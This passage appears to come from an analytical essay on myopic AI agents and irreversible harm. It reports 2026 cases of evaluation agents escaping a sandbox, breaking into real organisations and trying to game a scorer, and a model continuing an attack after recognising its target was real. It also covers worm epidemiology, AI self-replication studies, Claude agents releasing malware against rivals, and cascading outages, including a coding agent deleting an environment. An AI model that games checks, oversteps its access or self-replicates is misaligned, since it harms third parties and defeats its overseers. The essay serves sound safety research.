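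He also names an exception, that an AI that mismanages the power grid could trigger a nuclear war. He claims that the pressure making catastrophic policies optimal tends to come from power-seeking, so his claim allows for other causes.

A comment on his post, *Human values are complicated and fragile*, warns against concluding more than the wording supports. People teleported to the moon tend to die from lack of oxygen, but it doesn't follow that they would tend to survive with oxygen, because the moon would kill them in other ways. Similarly, even if power-seeking causes most catastrophes among far-sighted agents, removing it might not make catastrophe unlikely, because other causes may already be present.

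The commenter suggests a stricter version, in which any catastrophic optimal policy for a non-evil goal is catastrophic because of power-seeking. That version would be more useful for judging myopia, but Turner's power-grid example already seems to be a counterexample. The conjecture is probably best read as a claim about which dangers to expect from a far-sighted agent that does what its goal recommends. It is informal, and we can't use it to estimate what share of the danger would remain if the agent were careless, obedient or short-sighted.

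### What happened in July 2026

Two companies disclosed in July 2026 that their agents had broken into real organizations during cybersecurity tests. These incidents are the clearest evidence so far that agents can do harm outside a laboratory while trying only to complete a task.

OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws by having agents retrieve a hidden piece of text, called a flag, from a target program. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they got around both restrictions and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets. They obtained a limited amount of private data, and some agents copied private evaluation data into a public dataset. Hugging Face could cancel the stolen credentials, but nobody can be sure of recovering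 every copy of published data.

Two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research investigated the agents' behavior over six days at OpenAI. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 took part in the attack. The agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test's automated scorer worked so they could make it accept a cheat. Stealing the answers seemed less important to them, since many already believed their tasks were impossible.

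The investigators looked more closely at 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An AI analysis found that 97 of them were interested in the scorer or its code and 89 in solutions or in records of earlier attempts. The scorer was the main motive for around 60% of the agents, and solutions or records for roughly 30%. Wijk and colleagues did not have time to check these classifications carefully, and the model that made them, GPT-5.6 Sol, had itself taken part in the attack. OpenAI gives more weight to agents looking for solutions online, but on either account the agents wanted to pass a test.

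They pursued this aim very persistently. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their shared message board came from those 198. The attack did not improve their scores. Most of the agents already had the correct flag, which they had worked out by cheating, but they believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained it, which OpenAI's version did not do.

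The aim sometimes extended beyond one task, though. Some agents risked or gave up their own chance of success to gather information that would help others after they had stopped running. One agent passed its notes to another that had the same task and a larger budget. An agent that cared only about its own episode would have had no reason to do either. OpenAI believes this cooperation began as a side effect of training in which agents work together. The effort outlasted many individual runs and adapted to obstacles, so it resembled sustained agency more than a single reckless act.

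Anthropic's cases were smaller. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which a Claude model had gained access to real systems. Four of the runs affected the same organization and the other two affected one organization each, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding with its testing partner had left them connected to the internet. The models were trying to find a flag and mistook the real companies they reached for part of the exercise.

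The three models reacted differently to signs that their targets were real. Opus 4.7 eventually recognized this in all four of its runs but carried on, reaching several hundred rows of live data in one database. An unreleased research model stopped once it concluded that the company it had broken into was real. Anthropic saw "no evidence" in any of the runs that a model was pursuing a goal of its own, and Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* drew a similar conclusion about both companies' models. However, Anthropic was judging its own models, and a month later its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) described an independent review with METR as still being planned.

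All of these attacks took many steps, so they are better evidence that an agent can cause harm without a long-term goal than that it can cause harm in one step. Strict myopia might have prevented much of the damage by removing the incentive for long preparations.

One part of the third model's attack comes closer to a single ruinous step. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public registry, which it believed was part of the simulation. The package was available for about an hour, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. One of them belonged to a security company whose scanner installs new packages automatically. The model had not known the company existed, but it used the credentials it obtained to get further into the company's systems. Preparing the upload took considerable effort, and so did breaking further into the security company. But once the package was public,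 the 15 systems ran it without further action by the model. The registry's security systems then removed it, which kept the incident from growing.

Early in the run, Mythos 5 reasoned that publishing the package would be unacceptable if the internet were real. It then convinced itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers gave the year as 2026. Requiring an overseer's approval probably would not have prevented the upload, because Anthropic and its testing partner also believed that the computers had no internet access.

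## How does one release of self-copying code get beyond recall?

The package that Mythos 5 published could harm only the systems that downloaded it from one registry, so the registry could stop the spread by removing it. A worm, by contrast, copies itself from one computer to another without human help, and every computer it infects becomes another source. After the first few generations, deleting the original no longer stops the spread, and whoever released the worm has little more power to recall it than anyone else.

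### How the copies multiply

The simplest model of a worm's spread is the logistic equation, which biologists also use for populations with limited room to grow:

$$\frac{da}{dt} = K a (1 - a)$$

Here $a$ is the share of vulnerable computers the worm has infected, and $da/dt$ is how fast that share grows. $K$ is the number of new infections that one infected computer causes per unit of time while almost all the others are still clean. The equation includes $a$ because every infected computer goes on to infect more, and $1 - a$ because attempts to infect computers that already have the worm are wasted.

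Early on, $1 - a$ is close to 1 and the number of infections doubles every $\ln 2 / K$, or about $0.69/K$. Near the end, $1 - a$ is close to 0 and growth stops because few clean computers remain. Once the first copy is running, growth depends only on $K$ and on how many vulnerable computers are left, not on anything the author does.

Slammer, also known as Sapphire, began to spread shortly before 05:30 UTC on 25 January 2003 through a flaw in Microsoft database software. Moore, Paxson and colleagues estimated in *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* that the number of infected computers doubled every 8.5 seconds during the first minute. They counted about 75,000 infected computers and thought the true number was higher. At that initial rate, growing from one infected computer to 75,000 would take $\log_2 75{,}000 \approx 16.2$ doublings, or 138 seconds.

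That figure assumes pure doubling. With $K = 0.69/8.5$, or about 0.082 per second, the logistic equation gives a slower finish:

| Seconds after release | Infected, pure doubling | Infected, logistic equation | Share of 75,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 133 | 133 | 0.2% |
| 120 | 17,800 | 14,400 | 19% |
| 138 | 77,000 | 38,000 | 51% |
| 165 | 697,000 | 67,700 | 90% |

Moore and colleagues put $K$ at about 7 per minute, which in the equation would double the infections every 5.9 seconds. They seem to have counted a doubling as the time in which each infected computer infects one more, which is about 8.5 seconds at that rate. The table uses the slower figure, but either one leads to the same conclusion. In this model, 99.8% of the vulnerable computers were still clean after one minute, and an administrator who noticed the worm then had 78 seconds before it reached half of them.

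### Why Slammer took ten minutes

Slammer took about ten minutes to infect 90% of the vulnerable computers, while the equation predicts less than three. The equation assumes that every infected computer keeps looking for new victims at the same rate. But Slammer's copies sent out attempts as fast as their network connections allowed, so they soon competed with one another for capacity. After about three minutes the worm was making 55 million attempts per second across the internet, and growth slowed because large parts of the network could not carry any more. Moore and colleagues estimate that at that rate the worm needed a little over ten minutes to cover 90% of the internet.

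People barely slowed the worm. Many sites began blocking its traffic within an hour, which was quick for the time, and the traffic was unusually easy to recognize and block without disturbing anything important. But the earliest blocking came long after the worm had infected almost every computer it could. Moore and colleagues conclude that defenses against such worms have to be automatic. They add that if the worm had stopped spreading after ten minutes, identifying the attack would probably have taken hours or days, and investigators might never have found many of the infected machines.

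A small addition to the equation shows what recalling a worm would require. Suppose defenders clean infected computers at an average rate $\mu$, and a cleaned computer can catch the worm again until somebody fixes the flaw. Then

$$\frac{da}{dt} = K a (1 - a) - \mu a$$

When few computers are infected, the right-hand side is close to $(K - \mu)a$, so the worm dies out if $\mu$ is greater than $K$ and spreads if $\mu$ is smaller. To contain Slammer, defenders would have had to clean each computer within about 12 seconds of its infection, on average. Code Red, a worm that infected more than 359,000 computers in July 2001, doubled every 37 minutes, so defenders would have had about 53 minutes. That is still very fast for an organization that has to notice the problem first, but it is physically possible.

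Prevention before the release works better, though partial prevention gains little time. Microsoft had published a fix for the flaw about six months before Slammer appeared. A worm that picks addresses at random finds vulnerable computers at a rate proportional to how many there are, so if owners had fixed half of the 75,000 computers, $K$ would have halved and the doubling time would have risen to 17 seconds. The worm would then have needed about 15 doublings, or a little over four minutes, to infect the other half if its growth had not slowed.

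Slammer did harm by flooding networks and knocking out database servers, though it had no destructive function. *Slammer Worm Dissection* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) lists canceled flights, failures in part of Bank of America's cash machine network, and the failure of data-entry terminals at the 911 emergency service in Bellevue, Washington. Owners could clean their computers afterwards, but that did not undo these disruptions.

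The worm did all this although its author, who has not come forward, made two mistakes in the code that picked addresses to attack. *Slammer Worm Dissection* rates the author's skill as "decent, but not remarkable". The worm spread so far mainly because of the network and the thousands of unpatched copies of Microsoft's software.

### The Morris worm

Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released one of the first internet worms on the evening of 2 November 1988. A friend said Morris wrote it just to see whether it could be done. Morris said he did not mean it to be destructive, but one design choice caused it to do damage.

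The worm could check whether a computer already had a copy. Morris worried that administrators would defeat the check by making their computers falsely report one, so he had the worm install itself about one time in seven even when a copy was reported. As a result, the same computer could be infected repeatedly, and each new copy slowed it further until it was unusable.

In the logistic equation, the factor $1 - a$ normally stops growth, because attempts on infected computers produce no new copies. Under Morris's rule, one such attempt in seven still produced a copy. Even with every vulnerable computer infected, the number of copies would have kept growing at a seventh of the original rate until the machines were overloaded. Morris had chosen the number to keep his worm from disappearing and had apparently not worked out what it would do on a network full of infected computers. Michael Rabin,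 the computer scientist whose work on randomization had inspired the rule, later said that Morris should have tried the worm on a simulator first.

According to the appeals court that upheld his conviction, Morris also tried to stop the worm when he saw that computers were crashing. He contacted a friend at Harvard, and they sent out an anonymous message explaining how to kill the worm and prevent reinfection. But the worm had clogged the network so badly that the message got through too late.

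Clifford Stoll, a systems administrator who helped fight the worm, found that it had infected two thousand computers within fifteen hours and that removing it often took two days. Many accounts give a total of 6,000, but that number is poorly sourced. The programmer Paul Graham, who says he was there when the number originated, recalls that somebody guessed that the internet had 60,000 computers and that the worm might have reached a tenth of them. Regional networks disconnected from the rest of the internet for several days to avoid reinfection while they cleaned their machines. By the definition used so far, the infection was reversible, at a cost that the court put at between $200 and $53,000 per installation, but the lost working days could not be recovered.

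### Stopping the spread and getting the data back

The 2017 worms WannaCry and NotPetya did worse damage because they attacked data. Halstead and Righetti (2026), in *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, a report for the research organization GovAI, use the term "data-damaging worms" for those that encrypt, wipe or corrupt files. They estimate that WannaCry caused about $1 billion in economic damage and NotPetya about $10 billion, and they think these were plausibly the most costly cyberattacks ever.

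WannaCry largely stopped spreading after seven hours because its code contained an accidental kill switch, but the switch did nothing for files the worm had already encrypted. The attackers behind NotPetya meant to limit the damage to Ukraine, but the malware caused severe harm around the world. Paying the ransom it demanded could not bring victims' files back. Companies could rebuild their computers and restore whatever they had stored elsewhere, but any file with no other copy was lost. The $10 billion damage estimate for NotPetya includes both kinds of loss, so it doesn't show how much was permanent.

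Halstead and Righetti argue that modest changes to the code could have raised the damage from either worm to around $100 billion. This is an order-of-magnitude estimate, but it suggests that much of what limited WannaCry's damage was what the *AgentAbstain* study would call accidental safety. Neither worm's creators had real control over it after release. WannaCry's creators built in a switch without intending to, and the other group failed to keep its worm inside one country.

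These worms were easy to release, but preparing them depended on rare and powerful tools. The US National Security Agency had developed the methods of entry, which a group called the Shadow Brokers leaked in April 2017. Both attacks used them within two months. Halstead and Righetti therefore see developing such tools as the main obstacle for would-be attackers. From 1998 to 2005, individual hackers regularly launched worms that reached thousands to tens of millions of systems. Better security has since made this much harder, and recent major attacks have come from states.

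To estimate what AI might change, they asked cybersecurity experts and experienced forecasters to suppose that AI let a quarter of moderately skilled lone hackers develop such tools within three months, using freely released models without safeguards. Under that assumption, the median estimate of the chance of a worm causing at least $10 billion of damage in 2026 roughly tripled, and expected annual damage rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars. Only 17 to 21 people answered each round, and they disagreed widely about the details. They answered between July 2025 and January 2026, before Anthropic's Mythos models sharply improved on earlier models at this kind of work, so their median forecasts that AI would reach this level in 2029 or 2031 now look too late.

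### Worms that run on AI models

In the GovAI scenario, AI helps a person write an ordinary worm. Researchers have also begun to test whether an AI model could be part of the worm itself. The worm would carry or download the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and run the model on the computers it infects. The model would work out how to get into the next computer.

*RepliBench* (Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues, 2025) divides this ability into obtaining resources, getting hold of the weights, installing them on other computers and keeping the copies running, and tests it with 86 tasks in 20 families. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 50% on 15 families, and on 9 when only the hardest versions were counted. The score is the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds, so a model that succeeds in 7% of single attempts already passes 50%. The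 models did well at some parts, such as renting computers, but had trouble with identity checks and with setting up copies that kept running. Black and colleagues concluded that the models did not yet pose a credible threat.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which published the tests, cautions that success on every part would not guarantee success on the whole. An agent that gets each of ten steps right 90% of the time completes all ten in a row only about 35% of the time.

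AI models have since become able to complete the whole sequence under easy conditions. In a May 2026 study, Anthropic's Claude Opus models replicated themselves more than 80% of the time in some scenarios (Live Science, *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*).

A month later Guan and colleagues, led by Nicolas Papernot of the University of Toronto, presented a prototype worm built on freely available AI models. They released it on an isolated network of 33 machines, each with at least one real weakness, and let it run by itself for seven days. The Executive Brief's *Free AI models can now write worms that spread through enterprise networks* gives averages over 15 runs. The worm correctly identified 31.3 weaknesses, gained high-level access to 23.1 machines and copied itself to 20.4, or 62% of the network. Some copies were seven generations removed from the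 first. The Executive Brief also gives 73.8% as the share of the network the worm broke into, but 23.1 out of 33 is 70%. The 73.8% matches the share of the 31.3 identified weaknesses that the worm used.

The network ran no antivirus software, firewall or intrusion detection, so the results are a poor guide to a well-defended company. By design, the worm also had no means of concealment. It spread slowly compared with Slammer, which took under a minute to double between four and five times, enough to reach 20 machines from one.

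Papernot worries that there may be no single fix to apply. He told AFP, in an interview published by The Standard (2026), that older worms used a fixed set of flaws, so updating a device against those flaws protected it. An AI-driven worm can look for whatever weakness a particular device has, including a reused password or a badly configured database. In the equation, one update therefore removes far fewer computers from the vulnerable population than it once did. According to the team's summary on cleverhans, the worm also needs no commercial AI service, so no company can stop it by refusing requests or closing an account.

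### Anthropic's experiments of October 2026

Guan and colleagues' worm relied on computers powerful enough to run an AI model well. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Zhou and Freeman (2026) asked whether cheap internet-connected household devices could host such a worm instead. They concluded that small models "may be months away" from being capable enough. Both work for Anthropic, which published the report on 12 October.

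The evidence comes from separate experiments. In one, a model with 9 billion parameters, small by current standards, set up the software needed to run an AI model on 8 of 9 types of hardware. In another, an agent had to spread through a network of eight simulated devices and set up a model on each. *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers* (Tom's Hardware) reports that GLM-5.2, an openly released model with 744 billion parameters, reached all eight devices in four of five trials and seven in the other. No other openly released model that Anthropic tested completed the sequence without GLM-5.2 directing it. Models with 30 billion parameters or fewer could do many of the individual steps but made mistakes when combining them.

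However, GLM-5.2 was too large for the simulated devices, so it ran on a separate server and installed a much smaller model on each device instead of copying itself. None of the models was both small enough to fit on the devices and able to complete the sequence. The Korea Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate across smart-home devices, Anthropic warns* (2026) notes that the researchers had also removed some security measures from the test network and did not demonstrate replication through commercial data centers.

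Zhou and Freeman expect a model of 30 billion parameters or fewer to match GLM-5.2's level by the end of 2026, if small models keep improving at their historical rate. The forecast uses an index of general AI capability, so it assumes that a small model with the same general score would be as reliable at this particular task. It doesn't cover whether such a model could run fast enough on a cheap device. At the speeds Anthropic measured, the 9-billion-parameter model would take roughly 28 to 51 hours to set up a working model on a new host, and a 26-billion-parameter model would take 71 to 150 hours.

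Tom's Hardware calculates that infecting two million devices, the peak size of a large existing network of hijacked devices, would take about 6,300 years of agents' work even at 28 hours each. That total is correct, but the copies would share the work, so the spread would take far less time. Going from one device to two million takes 21 doublings, or about nine weeks at three days per doubling, provided that every copy works and immediately starts on the next device. Current small models fail too often for this, and household devices go offline. The calculation shows only that slow copying would not by itself keep such a worm small.

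Slow spread would also give defenders more time to clean infected devices. With a doubling time of three days, they would stop the worm by cleaning each device within a little over four days of its infection, on average, compared with 12 seconds for Slammer. Moving large models between devices would also create heavy traffic, which Tom's Hardware expects to be very easy to detect. But Zhou and Freeman point out that there would be no central point to shut off. Owners of household devices also seldom know when they are infected, and four days is not long to find and clean a device that nobody is watching. An AI-driven worm therefore looks easier to contain than Slammer but could be harder to eradicate.

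Outside experts found the work plausible but the evidence incomplete. Varun Chandrasekaran of the University of Illinois said that it matched other recent findings but that nobody had independently verified it, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Warns Of AI 'Worms' Spreading Across Smart Gadgets* (2026). Global News' *Rogue AI models could self-replicate in your smart ovens or TVs* (2026) reports that Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, saw "vendor exaggeration" in the work. Geo News' *Anthropic warns rogue AI could hijack internet, become impossible to shut down* (2026) quotes Jessica Ji of Georgetown University, who said the likelihood of such spread was unknown, "not zero, but nor is it guaranteed".

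The most specific criticism comes from Michael Bailey, a Georgia Tech professor who has studied worms since the early 2000s. In Engadget's *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?* he says that the break-in step in Anthropic's test was trivial and that the result was "not full propagation". He expects a real version to install a small coordinating program on most devices and take its instructions from elsewhere in the network. If he is right, defenders might have a few points to attack, which would weaken the claim that nobody could shut the worm off. He also thinks ordinary precautions, such as updates, good passwords and isolating devices from one another, would still work. Chris Canal, who runs a company that evaluates AI models, broadly accepts the forecast but would have put the serious danger in the summer of 2027.

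### One step or sustained agency?

Although preparing a worm takes many steps, releasing it is a clear case of one competent step, a single action that works well enough to cause harm without further action by whoever took it. Slammer also spread without any planning after its release. The whole program was 376 bytes long, about the length of a few sentences, and repeated the same simple routine on every computer it infected.

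An AI-driven worm is different after the release. The Toronto prototype examined each machine, chose a way in and carried on through successive generations for a week. This comes close to sustained agency, which means pursuing an aim over many steps and episodes and adjusting to obstacles. Antoine Casanova-Mazet, who works on AI adoption at HIM Business School, described the programs in the May study to Live Science as "more a worm with a planner attached", which also fits the Toronto prototype fairly well. Any sustained agency is in the copies, since the releaser takes only one step.

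Self-copying code can get beyond recall even if no copy has long-term goals. Suppose each copy's only objective is to install a working copy on another machine. Every copy would be myopic, but the chain could continue for months, because each copy hands the same task to the next. Engadget reports that in Anthropic's experiments, copies of a model could leave notes for their successors and got better at the setup over time. Copies that spread well would also become more common than copies that spread badly, much as the population-based training in Krueger and colleagues' experiments favored learners that increased their own future reward. However, Bailey notes that an AI worm would have to retrain its own model to change its behavior as some conventional worms do, and Anthropic did not attempt that.

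A myopic copy also has no reason to make another unless its task or reward calls for one, and for now a person usually supplies that task. Papernot stressed to AFP that a human launched his team's worm, and Chandrasekaran considers people who use AI to improve their attacks a bigger current threat than AI systems acting on their own. But an agent may also find that releasing self-copying code helps with its task. SecurityWeek's *Conflicting Test Goals Pushed Claude Agents to Deploy Self-Replicating Malware* describes an Anthropic test in which three copies of the same Claude model each had to convert the same software to a different programming language. None knew at first that the others existed. Over four hours, each concluded that the others were deliberately blocking its progress, and the agents released self-replicating malware against one another.

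Anthropic had set up the conflict, and each agent ran on its own virtual machine, so the test does not show how often this would happen in ordinary use. Still, the assignment was a routine programming job with no aim beyond it, so an agent whose objective ended with those four hours would have had the same reason to remove a rival.

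## How does one wrong command or update spread through connected systems?

A wrong command or faulty update can disable millions of computers if people have already connected them to the part that goes wrong, even though it can't spread itself as a worm does. An agent working on such a system could therefore cause a very large failure without writing any malicious code.

### Tight coupling

The classic account of such accidents is the sociologist Charles Perrow's *Normal Accidents* (1984), written after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. He classified systems by how tightly their parts are coupled and how complex their interactions are. In a tightly coupled system, a fault in one part reaches the next before people can step in, because the process can't pause and has little slack. Interactions are complex when parts affect one another in ways that designers did not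 plan and operators cannot immediately see.

A dam is tightly coupled but fairly simple, because people can predict where the water will go. A university is complex but loosely coupled, since a canceled lecture does not close the library. A nuclear plant is both complex and tightly coupled. Perrow called accidents in such systems "normal" because they follow from the design, not because they happen often. Operators need freedom to improvise when parts interact in surprising ways, but tight coupling leaves them no time. Adding safety devices can make matters worse, because they also interact with the rest of the system. Other researchers have objected that some organizations, such as aircraft carrier crews, run hazardous operations for years with few serious accidents.

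### How far a failure spreads

Suppose each failure causes $R$ further failures on average. One initial failure then causes $R$ failures in the next round, $R^2$ in the round after that, and so on. If $R$ is below 1, the expected total is

$$1 + R + R^2 + R^3 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-R}$$

With $R = 0.5$ the expected total is 2, and with $R = 0.9$ it is 10. Small changes in $R$ matter a lot near 1, since raising it from 0.9 to 0.95 doubles the total to 20. If $R$ is 1 or more, the formula no longer applies, and the failures are limited only by the number of connected systems or by someone stepping in.

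Individual cases can differ widely from the average of 10. If the number of further failures each failure directly causes varies randomly around 0.9 (following a Poisson distribution, the usual model for counts of independent events), 41% of initial failures cause no others. A few very long chains bring the average up to 10. Operators who have seen many faults stay small therefore can't conclude that the next one will too.

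$R$ can also rise during an accident. Suppose 100 servers share their work equally and each runs at 70% of its capacity. If 14 of them fail, the load on the others rises to 81%. If 30 fail, it reaches 100%, and any further failure overloads all the remaining servers.

Similarly, Microsoft's email service Exchange Online failed for almost a day on 12 November 2026. *Recent spate of outages attributed to technical issues* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that 450 million users lost access to their inboxes. A hidden defect made the servers handling email traffic freeze under heavy load. Microsoft (2026) identifies three conditions that triggered it: maintenance had reduced capacity, traffic from the company's chat service Teams had moved onto the same servers, and North American use was at its peak. Without the defect, these conditions together would have been harmless.

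When servers froze, an automatic system redirected their traffic to the others, which froze in turn. According to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Apologises for Massive Global Outage*, more than 80% of the servers were unresponsive in less than two hours. If the remaining 20% had received all the traffic, each would have had five times its usual traffic. Servers that engineers brought back froze again under the traffic that had built up. El Cronista's *Microsoft explains, step by step, how its major global outage happened* (2026) reports that Microsoft did not work out until 19:20 UTC, three hours into the outage, that the problem was missing servers and not a surge in traffic.

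Microsoft now plans to shrink its failure zones and divide the servers' capacity into separate parts, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft's Outlook outage came down to a perfect storm* (2026). An overload in one part could then spread less easily to the rest.

### Four earlier accidents

Knight Capital, a US stockbroker, lost more than $460 million on trades its computers made in 45 minutes on 1 August 2012. *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013), from the SEC, the US stock market regulator, traces the loss to a technician who installed new software on only seven of eight servers. The eighth still contained a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003, which split a customer's order into smaller ones and was supposed to stop once the order was filled. In 2005 Knight had moved the counter that triggered this stop, and nobody had retested the function.

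The new software reused the old function's switch, so customers' orders started the old function on the eighth server. It kept trading without a limit and turned 212 small orders into 4 million trades in 154 stocks, about 1,500 a second. Knight accounted for more than half of all trading in 37 of those stocks, and the price of each moved by more than 10%.

Knight's systems had sent staff 97 emails about an error before the market opened, but Knight had not designed them as alerts and nobody acted on them. Senior staff saw the unwanted positions growing soon after the opening. One account involved had a limit of $2 million, but exceeding it did not stop the orders. Technicians then tried to fix the problem by removing the new software from the seven servers that were working correctly, so those servers began running the old function too. Perrow would expect this kind of mistake from people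 who have minutes to understand an unplanned interaction. The SEC concluded that a simple double-check of the installation could have prevented the accident.

The second accident happened at Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents out computing and storage. On 28 February 2017 an engineer investigating a slow billing system entered a command to take a few servers offline. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon S3 Service Disruption* (2017), the engineer mistyped one input and removed many more servers than intended. Some of them supported the index that records where every stored object in the region is. AWS had to restart the index and another subsystem completely, which it had not done in its larger regions for many years. The restart took longer than expected because the service had grown so much.

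Other AWS services that used the storage failed too, as did outside products, including the workplace tools Slack and Trello (King, 2017, *Here's Why Amazon's Cloud Suffered a Meltdown This Week*). For two hours AWS could not update the status of individual services on its public dashboard, because the software for editing it depended on the failed storage. AWS has since changed the command so that it removes servers more slowly and cannot go below a minimum.

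CrowdStrike sells security software that runs deep inside the Windows operating system. On 19 July 2024 it sent customers' computers a file describing new patterns of attack. The file told the software to check 21 values, but the software had only 20 to check. According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), nobody had noticed the mismatch because earlier files had a wildcard, which matches anything, in the 21st position, so the software had never needed to look for the missing value. The new file had a specific pattern there, and Windows crashed when the software tried to read a value that did not exist. CrowdStrike's checking program had approved the file because it was written as if the software supplied 21 values.

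The outage affected more than 8 million computers, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage*. The failure reached all of them directly from a single source rather than passing from one computer to the next, so the cascade formula describes it poorly. Customers could choose to run an older version of the software, but CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) indicates that this did not apply to the pattern files. CrowdStrike withdrew the file quickly, but that protected only computers that had not yet received it. People at first had to repair the others by hand. CrowdStrike now releases such files in stages, so that a bad one should crash a small group of computers before it reaches the rest.

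The fourth accident began at 11:48 PM Pacific time on 19 October 2025, without anyone typing anything wrong. Computers find DynamoDB, an AWS database service, through DNS, the internet's address book. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) describes a program that writes plans for the service's addresses and three copies of a second program that apply them. AWS runs the copies independently so that the failure of one does no harm.

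That night one copy ran unusually slowly. It checked at the start that its plan was newer than the one in use, but before it applied the plan, another copy applied a much newer one. The slow copy then overwrote the newer plan with its old one. The fast copy deleted the old plan, which was now in use, during a routine clean-up of outdated plans. This left DynamoDB without an address, and none of the copies could repair the record. AWS had added the redundant copies for safety, but they made the accident possible, as Perrow had warned safety devices could.

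Engineers found the cause within 50 minutes and restored the address less than two hours later. But a system that manages AWS's physical servers depended on DynamoDB and had lost its connections with many servers during the outage. It tried to renew so many connections at once that the attempts expired before they were complete, which created still more attempts. AWS had no established procedure for this. After engineers fixed the problem, a backlog of network settings built up, and automatic health checks began taking healthy equipment out of service. The messaging app Signal was down for hours, according to heise online's *AWS Outage* (2025).

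| Accident | Age of the hidden fault | Faulty step reversed after | Service normal after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight Capital, 2012 | 7 years | 45 minutes | — |
| AWS storage, 2017 | No hidden fault | 4 h 17 min | 4 h 17 min, longer for dependent services |
| CrowdStrike, 2024 | 5 months | 78 minutes | 97% of computers after 6 days, 99% after 11 |
| AWS database, 2025 | Not known | 2 h 37 min | 14 h 32 min |
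| Microsoft email, 2026 | Over 3 months | 15 hours, on some servers | 23 h 50 min |

### What people could not get back

People restored the computers in all of these cases, usually within a day. The number of computers running CrowdStrike's software varies by about 1% from week to week, so restoring 99% of them is close to a full recovery. The technical failures were reversible by the definition used so far.

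These failures often had permanent effects on other people. Knight could stop its servers, but it had already bought and sold 397 million shares at prices its own orders had distorted. On the day of the CrowdStrike failure, Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Boston, canceled all non-urgent surgery and appointments. Restarting the computers could not undo the delay in those patients' care, and any harm from it would be spread over many people and hard to count. Deutscher reports that in November 2026 a faulty router at one site of the Federal Aviation Administration, the US air traffic authority, led to more than 12,000 flight cancellations.

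Exchange Online normally keeps trying to deliver a message for 24 hours, and Microsoft extended this to 48 during the outage. According to El Cronista, Microsoft found no business messages that were permanently lost. British police forces whose email and online reporting had failed told people with urgent concerns to telephone. Delays and substitutes like these are what Perrow meant by slack. Whether a system had slack seems to explain more about the permanent losses than the length of the outage does. Knight's accident lasted 45 minutes but left the clearest permanent loss of the five.

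When a fault stays hidden for months, the harm it causes can fall outside the period over which a myopic AI agent is rewarded. Suppose an agent had written the July 2026 fix that introduced Microsoft's defect, and its developers had scored the work when it passed its tests. The agent would have earned full reward, and no episode of ordinary length would have included the outage, because the fix ran worldwide for more than three months without trouble. Wider testing might have exposed the defect. ITPro's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026) reports that Microsoft's load tests tended to use its weaker machines, while the defect was worse on newer ones.

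### AI agents as the trigger

The best-known claim that an AI agent caused an outage is about Kiro, Amazon's coding agent. In February 2026 the Financial Times reported, citing unnamed Amazon employees, that Kiro had caused an interruption at AWS the previous December. According to The Verge's *Amazon blames human employees for an AI coding agent's mistake* (2026), one service was down for 13 hours in parts of mainland China after Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment" it was working on.

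Amazon replied that the cause was "user error", specifically misconfigured access controls, and that any developer tool or manual action could have had the same result. The interruption affected only Cost Explorer, which shows customers their spending, in one of 39 regions, and Amazon received no customer inquiries about it. CRN's *AWS Outage Was 'Not AI' Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms* adds that AWS called the involvement of AI tools a coincidence. GeekWire's *Amazon pushes back on Financial Times report* notes that the Financial Times had also claimed that AI tools caused at least one other AWS outage. Amazon called the claim of a second event entirely false.

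The two accounts of the December event are compatible. The access controls allowed the agent to delete the environment, and, if the employees are right, the agent chose to do so. Amazon's statement doesn't directly deny that Kiro deleted it. The company's remedies included a rule that a colleague must review access to live systems, which would guard against mistakes by a person or an agent. The agent's exact role remains uncertain because Amazon sells Kiro and has an interest in defending it, while the employees are anonymous.

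Three weeks later Amazon published a second correction, about outages on its shopping website. In *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)*, Quinn (2026) thought that Amazon's communications had shifted from "informing" to "coping". According to Amazon, none of the outages involved code written by AI. In one of them, an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon blamed its systems for letting the engineer's error affect more than it should have.

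AI had a less direct part in some of the outages that hit US banks and government agencies in November 2026. Officials ruled out a cyberattack. AI models had found thousands of software flaws in the preceding months, and companies were hurrying to install fixes before attackers could use them. Forlini (2026) reports in *A failure of implementation* that a spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner's team linked badly installed fixes to the bank outages and to the failure of an internal network at the National Security Agency. Bank of America had 3,000 of its own staff and 1,000 hired contractors repairing flaws that Anthropic's Mythos model had exposed.

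*Banks and the NSA Admit That Yes, It Was AI* (Tangermann, 2026) quotes a congressional official who said that organizations were pushing through more fixes at once than "the system was designed for". The headline overstates AI's role, because AI only found the flaws and people installed the fixes. The explanation also doesn't cover every outage that month, since Microsoft ruled out AI tools as a cause of its own.

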